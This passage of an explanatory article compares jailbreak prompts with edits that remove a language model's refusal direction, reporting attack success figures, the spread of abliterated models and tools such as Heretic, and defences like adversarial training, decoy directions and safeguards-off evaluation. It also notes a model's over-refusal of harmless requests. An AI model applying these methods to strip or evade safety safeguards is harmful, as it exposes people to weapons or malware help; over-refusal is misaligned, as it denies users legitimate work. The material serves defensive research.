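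A multiple-choice score also can't show whether someone has removed refusal from a model. Removing the refusal direction left Llama's letter probabilities almost unchanged but lowered the probability of refusal on the open questions. An original model and its edited copy could therefore get the same score but behave very differently in conversation. The paper recommends reporting open-ended results alongside multiple-choice ones.

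### Prompts and model changes compared

The table describes typical cases.

| | Jailbreak prompt | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|
| What is changed | The input text | The weights, or the activations while the model runs |
| Access needed | Usually a chat window or API, though finding some prompts requires the weights | The weights, or control of the software running the model |
| Persistence | Lasts only while the text is in the conversation | Edited weights stay changed in every copy, and steering lasts while it is switched on |
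| Reach across requests | From one request to many, depending on the prompt | Usually all requests, or a designated set |
| What an experiment can show about cause | That a difference in text changes refusal | That an internal part affects refusal of the same text |
| Cost to capability | From slight to severe, for the replies that follow the prompt | From slight to severe, possibly on unrelated requests too |
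| Remedies | More safety training, filters, and monitoring of activations | Mainly protection built in before release, since whoever runs an edited copy can remove outside safeguards |

Jailbreak prompts show that text people can send changes a model's behaviour. They are weaker evidence of the internal cause, because a new prompt changes many things at once, including length, subject and style. Arditi and colleagues used random suffixes to rule out length as the cause, but controlling for everything else is difficult. By changing the model, researchers can test one internal part while the text stays the same. But such a change can produce activations that no ordinary prompt would, so it may show what can control refusal without showing what normally does.

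Neither approach is always less damaging, because the cost to capability depends on the particular edit or prompt.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues compared their weight edit with several jailbreak methods on 159 requests from HarmBench. Some of the methods used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which chooses the tokens of an adversarial suffix using calculations from a model's weights. The table gives the percentage of requests that drew harmful answers when each model had its default system prompt.

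| Model | Weight edit | GCG, a new suffix for each request | GCG, one suffix for many requests | Human-written jailbreaks | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6 | 34.5 | 20.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9 | 28.0 | 8.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4 | 36.0 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 79.5 | 73.3 | 28.4 | 7.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 83.5 | 75.5 | 31.5 | 9.5 |

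In Qwen, using one edit to the model for all requests worked about as well as optimising a separate suffix for each request. In Llama 2, the separate suffixes worked much better, but the edit's low scores depended on the default system prompt. The comparison covers old models and doesn't equalise the effort spent on each method, so it shows only that neither approach was consistently more effective at the time.

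### How far the distinction holds

Some of this evidence counts against treating jailbreak prompts and model changes as separate subjects, because both can weaken the same refusal direction. Ball and colleagues could make models answer harmful requests by adding jailbreak vectors to their activations, with no jailbreak in the text. Swain and Dutta produced a similar effect by amplifying features that jailbreak prompts also strengthen. The tools can also overlap, since GCG uses the model's internals to find its jailbreak text.

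The distinction between jailbreak prompts and changes to the model depends on where someone intervenes, not on how the model then behaves. Someone who types a GCG suffix into a chat window sends text to an unchanged model, even if finding the suffix required access to the weights. The provider can look for that text, block it or train the model to refuse it. An edited model needs no unusual text to comply, so looking for suspicious prompts would not reveal the edit.

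Knowing whether a method acts on the prompt or the model is less useful for predicting its persistence and reach. A system prompt is text, but it can apply to every conversation in a product for months. Activation steering changes the model's processing, but its operator can switch it on for a single reply. The persistence and reach rows of the comparison describe tendencies and can't be used to classify a method.

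Prefilling the start of the reply also changes only text, but it is a harder case. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports that prefilling reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The prefilled words come after the request, so they can't alter the activations the model has already computed for it, and those activations indicated that the requests were harmful just as strongly as before.

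The forced words seem to work mostly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue text. When the researcher stopped the early part of the reply from attending to them, refusal rose from 3% to 24%. When the researcher blocked the same amount of attention to other tokens instead, refusal was 1%. In the base version of the model, which had no safety training, blocking attention to the forced words reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%. Because the effect also occurs without safety training, it can't consist mainly of disabling something that safety training added. This fits Wei and colleagues' explanation that a refusal is unlikely to follow a cooperative opening.

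Prefilling therefore works differently from a suffix that weakens the refusal direction before the reply begins, even though both change only the input. Methods are classified by where they make their change, so two methods in the same class can work differently.

The boundary between jailbreak prompts and changes to the model is partly a convention at the point where text is converted into vectors. Someone with access to the weights could leave the prompt unchanged and alter the vectors that represent its tokens, so that they no longer match any possible text. Under the definition used here, this is a change to the model because the activations change while the text stays the same. It also requires the same access as other changes to activations. But the altered vectors may affect later layers much as a carefully chosen suffix would.

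There are practical reasons to study jailbreak prompts and changes to the model separately, even where their mechanisms overlap. Researchers measuring the effect of an edit to the model need to keep the whole prompt fixed, including the answer format. Researchers testing a defence against jailbreak prompts need to know what text an attacker can send and whether the attacker also controls the start of the reply.

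An experiment that combines jailbreak prompts with a model edit could show how much their mechanisms overlap. Researchers would test an original model and an edited copy on plain harmful requests and on jailbreak versions of the same requests. Suppose the original refuses 90% of the plain requests and 50% of the jailbreak versions, while the edited copy refuses 60% of the plain requests. If the jailbreak and the edit weaken the same signal, the jailbreak might lower the edited copy's refusal rate only slightly, perhaps to 55%. If they work independently, it might lower the rate to about 33%, the same proportional fall as in the original. The edit would have to leave some refusals in place, because otherwise the jailbreak could not lower the refusal rate any further.

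## How well released models resist having refusal removed

A provider can respond to a jailbreak prompt by blocking it or retraining the model, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor or correct an edited copy on someone else's computer. Any resistance the model has to editing must therefore be present at release.

### The spread of edited models

The model-sharing site Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models at the end of May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to an NPR report that appeared on WXXI News as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. A Financial Times investigation from the same week, which also ran in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, cites Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created the removal program Heretic. He said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models since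 its release in 2025, and that those models had 13 million downloads.

These counts measure supply better than use. One person can download a model many times, and nobody can observe what people do with a copy offline. Evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal. For example, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, and a user of a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to someone who wanted help with scam calls.

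Removing refusal also takes much less skill than it used to. The Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. In tests it ran with the AI security company Alice, edited models responded to requests about biological weapons and malware that the originals would have declined. The tests did not establish whether the answers were correct.

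Edited models are now a commercial product too. Wright (2026) reported in Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that the Californian start-up Abliteration launched an edited version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, on 31 August 2026. Customers use it through a web browser or an API, so they don't need the hardware to run it. Unlike the developer of a downloaded model, the company can still monitor and change what it hosts. A spokesperson said its models would not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, the company also offers a moderation layer that lets customers add their own restrictions, but had no robust identity checks at launch.

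The company says on its website that the edit leaves the model's other abilities unchanged. The research does not support a claim that strong, because Fafuła found changes in judgement.

### Arguments over unrestricted models

Supporters argue that security teams need models that will imitate an attacker. Abliteration's co-founder said the aim was to let defenders "move as fast as possible". Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that unrestricted models can help catch criminals and support cybersecurity research, though his company also warns about their dangers. Some security firms find the models useful for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune a model themselves.

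Weidmann's argument is political. A few large companies decide what their models will discuss, which Weidmann says creates a stifling intellectual climate. Weidmann also argues that if only powerful organisations had unrestricted models, they could entrench their power permanently.

Critics expect people to use the models for harm. The safety researcher Andrew Yoon compared the models to sociopaths. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a US counterterrorism research consortium, sees a legitimate use in simulating attacks, but worries that edited models encourage users as well as informing them. In demonstrations, some edited models responded cheerfully to violent plans, which could push an isolated person further towards violence. A refusal rate would not measure this encouragement, because two models can answer the same request but differ greatly in how much they encourage the user.

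Some of the demand for removing refusal comes from over-refusal. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. Wright calls removing safeguards altogether a reckless response, and this criticism is supported by the fact that more selective corrections exist. Those corrections would not satisfy a security team that needs a model to write working attacks, but selective editing might.

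### Older and newer releases compared

Newer models should be harder to edit if developers are getting better at protecting refusal. Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA) optimises weights without assuming a refusal direction, and its developer reports that removing such directions increasingly fails on recent models. In November 2026, Young tested this claim on five pairs of older and newer releases, editing both models in each pair by the same methods and measuring how many of 972 held-out harmful requests they still refused.

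The table gives the refusal rate of the newer release minus that of the older one, in percentage points. A positive number means the newer model refused more. The direction-based column averages three methods, or four for the last pair.

| Older and newer release | Unedited | After direction-based removal | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
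| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The OLMo pair fits the developer's claim best. Before editing, the two models refused about equally often, but the newer one refused far more often than the older one after every direction-based edit. After one such edit, the older model refused 3.6% of requests and the newer one refused 65.0%. The newer model refused only 10.8% after ARA, so its resistance was specific to direction-based edits. The cause is unknown. Young cites work on a much smaller OLMo model in which more varied refusal openings made removing a single direction less effective.

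The other pairs give weaker evidence. In both Qwen pairs and the Mistral Small pair, the newer model already refused more before any edit. After subtracting that difference, the increase in refusal after direction-based editing almost disappears for the Qwen pairs and becomes a fall of about 19 points for Mistral Small. Gemma's increase came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code, on which refusal rose by 49.3 points. Refusal fell by 6.8 points on the other 772 requests.

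Results also vary widely between runs. Young ran each edit once on the four main pairs but twice on the small Qwen pair, where the second run typically changed a model's refusal rate by 9.4 points and once by 25.2. In the second run, the 14.2-point difference between that pair's models after ARA fell to zero. Young allowed for this variation in two ways, and only OLMo's increase after the direction-based edit exceeded it under both.

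How many refusals remained also depended on how hard Young searched for a good edit. Young's best edits left Olmo-3.1-32B refusing 10.8% of the requests and Qwen3.8-27B, which seemed the most resistant release, refusing 14.0%. Versions of these models that other people had published refused only 0.7% and 1.4%, and their average scores on capability tests stayed within a point of the originals'.

### Training with the refusal direction removed

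The most direct defence is to train a model to refuse even when its refusal direction is missing. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, fine-tuned models on harmful requests paired with refusals, and removed the direction from the activations in some of the training steps. Let $M_r$ be the model *M* with its refusal direction *r* removed, and let *q* be the probability of removing it. Training minimises

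$$L=-q\,\mathbb{E}_{H}\big[\log M_r(y\mid x)\big]-(1-q)\,\mathbb{E}_{H}\big[\log M(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{O}\big[\log M(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first two terms average over harmful requests *x* with refusals *y*, and the third averages over harmless requests with helpful answers. The first term can fall only if the model learns another way to refuse. The refusal direction shifts as the weights change, so Yu and colleagues recalculated it every few steps.

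The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that drew harmful answers after removal of the refusal direction.

| Model | No extra training | Same data, direction left in | Direction removed in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |

The middle column shows that additional refusal training is not enough. MMLU scores stayed within a point of the original models' scores. Three other defences, which train a model against adversarial text or other disturbances to its activations, still allowed attack success rates of 37% to 45% on Llama 3 8B. They were much better at stopping jailbreak prompts than an edit they had not been designed to resist.

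*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes a similar method that removes the direction at random during fine-tuning. It uses a direction computed once in advance, because directions recalculated during training proved unstable. According to Young, the method reduced attack success by about 95%.

Someone who removes one direction can still measure the activations again and remove another. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model in rounds to prepare it for this. Each round disables every refusal mechanism found so far and trains the model to refuse using a new one, so that others remain if one is disabled. The training also includes ordinary requests because the model might otherwise learn to refuse everything.

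### Longer refusals

The short, formulaic wording of standard refusals may concentrate the refusal signal in one direction. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues tried to spread out that signal by changing how models word their refusals. They fine-tuned three models on 4,289 harmful requests, each paired with a reply that gives a neutral overview of the topic, then refuses and explains why. They also included 5,711 ordinary requests with ordinary answers.

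After the refusal direction was removed, the original models still refused 14% to 21% of harmful requests, while the models trained on longer refusals refused 91% to 97%. Removal also did more damage to these models. Llama 2 7B's MMLU score fell from 46.4% to 41.8%, and about a tenth of its replies became incoherent. This fits the idea that refusal had become harder to separate from general ability.

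Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. A reply that begins with an overview doesn't have to express a refusal in its first few words, so the activations just before the reply may contain less information about whether one is coming. A search for the direction at that point could then miss the mechanism that produces the refusal later. Abu Shairah and colleagues tested only single-direction removal, on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, so searching for the direction further into the reply might work better. Their judge also classified replies as safe or unsafe, so a harmless overview with no refusal could count as a refusal.

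### Disguising the refusal direction

Other defences leave the refusal mechanism alone and make it harder to find. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) alter a few little-used neurons so that harmful requests produce a large decoy signal perpendicular to the refusal direction. Estimating the refusal direction with a difference in means then picks up mostly the decoy.

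For example, suppose refusal lies along the first of two axes, and harmful and harmless activations differ on average by (3, 0). If the decoy adds 9 along the second axis, the difference becomes (3, 9), which points in the direction (0.32, 0.95). If a later component writes (1, 0), ablating that direction from its output leaves (0.9, −0.3), so the component keeps 90% of its contribution to refusal.

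In Llama 3 8B, the decoys reduced the success rate of standard direction removal from 85% to 1.8%, and that of Heretic from 88.7% to 18%. But an attacker who repeatedly measured and removed new directions succeeded on 65% of requests. The same attack succeeded on 58% against the best trained defence in the comparison.

Adding decoys takes about two minutes on one GPU and needs no fine-tuning, so it is practical for a developer that releases models often. But Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker does not fine-tune the model and has no copy without decoys. If the developer has already released the original, anyone can edit that instead.

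*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) tests a defense that hides the refusal direction, and finds that it gives little protection. The defense replaces the activations that lead to refusal with random substitutes and adjusts later weights to work with them. After the refusal direction was removed, the defended Llama 3 8B refused only 2.2 percentage points more often than the undefended model. Gemma 2 9B refused 14.7 points more often, but it produced harmful output at about the same rate as before.

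### Training against tampering

Some defences protect refusal against fine-tuning. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and teaches the model to still prefer refusals afterwards. SEAM alters the model so that fine-tuning it to give harmful answers also damages its general ability.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested both against removal of the refusal direction. The table shows the percentage of requests from three collections that Llama 3.1 8B answered harmfully before and after removal.

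| Defence | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 → 85 | 5 → 97 | 7 → 97 |
| SEAM | 2 → 73 | 0 → 96 | 1 → 93 |
| TAR | 5 → 26 | 4 → 62 | 29 → 33 |

SEAM gave almost no protection on two of the collections. Its safeguard activates only when an attacker fine-tunes the model, so edits without fine-tuning don't trigger it. TAR did better, but Kuo and colleagues report a second set of results in which its HarmBench figure after refusal removal is 77%, so it is unclear how much better.

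The scoring favoured the attacker, since a request counted as a success if any of 96 edits produced a harmful answer. Even so, a single edit chosen in advance made the SEAM model answer 58% of the BeaverTails requests and 84% of the AdvBench requests. Kuo and colleagues then added direction removal to the training of both defences, which lowered attack success by 10% to 20%.

### Leaving out hazardous knowledge

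All of these defences protect refusal but leave the model with the knowledge it would use to answer. A developer can instead filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data. Removing refusal then makes the model more willing to answer, but doesn't necessarily make it more dangerous. Early research cited by WXXI News found that filtering out material on making biological weapons can reduce how often a model gives information that could be used for harm. OpenAI used filtered data for its open-weight GPT-OSS models.

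Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that filtering harmful data out of training could leave a model unable to recognise malicious use. Ethayarajh also doubts that filtering is enough to make a model behave well. It suits narrow subjects that a developer can identify in the training data. It is much less suited to fraud or malware, which draw on ordinary writing and programming skills. It also can't stop a user from giving the model the missing documents.

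Young cites a 2026 method that does not stop people from removing refusal, but makes the model answer most hazardous requests with false information once they have. This might frustrate an attacker, but it would also mislead a security researcher using an edited copy for legitimate work.

### Proposals from lawmakers and developers

In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of abliterated models. One of them, Andy Ogles, said it was frightening how easily people could get such software and use it to build weapons. In August, the Trump administration introduced a framework under which the largest US developers voluntarily submit new models for a government safety check before release. According to Wright, open-source models are exempt, and as of early September no other federal policy required developers to include specific safeguards. Chris McGuire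 of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that US companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation.

The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, recommends that developers assess a model's potential for harm before releasing it. It also notes that hosting platforms can restrict access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. Such restrictions would make edited models harder to find but wouldn't affect copies people already have. Weidmann is preparing to keep Heretic available if platforms such as Hugging Face start removing abliterated models. GitHub, which hosts the program, bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code that could be used to develop malware, because it is useful for education and security research.

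Google told the Financial Times that abliteration is a known challenge for all open models and that its own models undergo rigorous safety evaluations before launch. A person close to Meta said that the company withholds models that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it can sufficiently reduce that risk.

Licence terms can't prevent people from editing a model to remove refusal. Young withheld five edited versions of Gemma 2 because Google's terms forbid attempts to circumvent safety filters, but other people had already published versions of the same model with refusal removed.

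### Testing with safeguards off

Anyone can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so an evaluation before release should include a copy without them. Suppose a model answers 5 of 100 hazardous questions correctly because it refuses most of them, and an edited copy answers 60 correctly. An ordinary user would get the first result, but the second is a better estimate of what a determined user could get. If the developer had filtered the relevant knowledge out of the pretraining data, the edited copy should still score low, so this test can also show whether the filtering worked.

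*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) provides software for such evaluations of open-weight models, including both fine-tuning and removal of the refusal direction. Removing the direction needs less computing power than fine-tuning and, in the toolkit's tests, better preserved the quality of answers to harmless open-ended questions. This matters because testing a damaged model would underestimate the original's capabilities. Developers can also test a version without safety training, as Anthropic did with an earlier snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.1.

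Testing a model with its safeguards off gives a lower bound on the worst case, because the edited copy may still refuse some questions or have lost some of its ability, and a better edit might reveal more. A single failed edit is therefore weak evidence of safety. In Young's study, removing the difference-in-means direction left Gemma-4-31B refusing 90.1% of harmful requests, about as many as before, but another edit, ARA, left it refusing 0.6%.

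Young recommends auditing a model with at least one direction-based method and one optimisation method, repeating each edit, and using prompts from more than one source. Young also recommends scoring replies with at least two judges and having people check a sample, because automatic judges can be unreliable on edited models. The same tests would suit a proposed defence, since most of the defences above looked strong against the edit they were designed to resist, but several were much weaker against a different or repeated edit.
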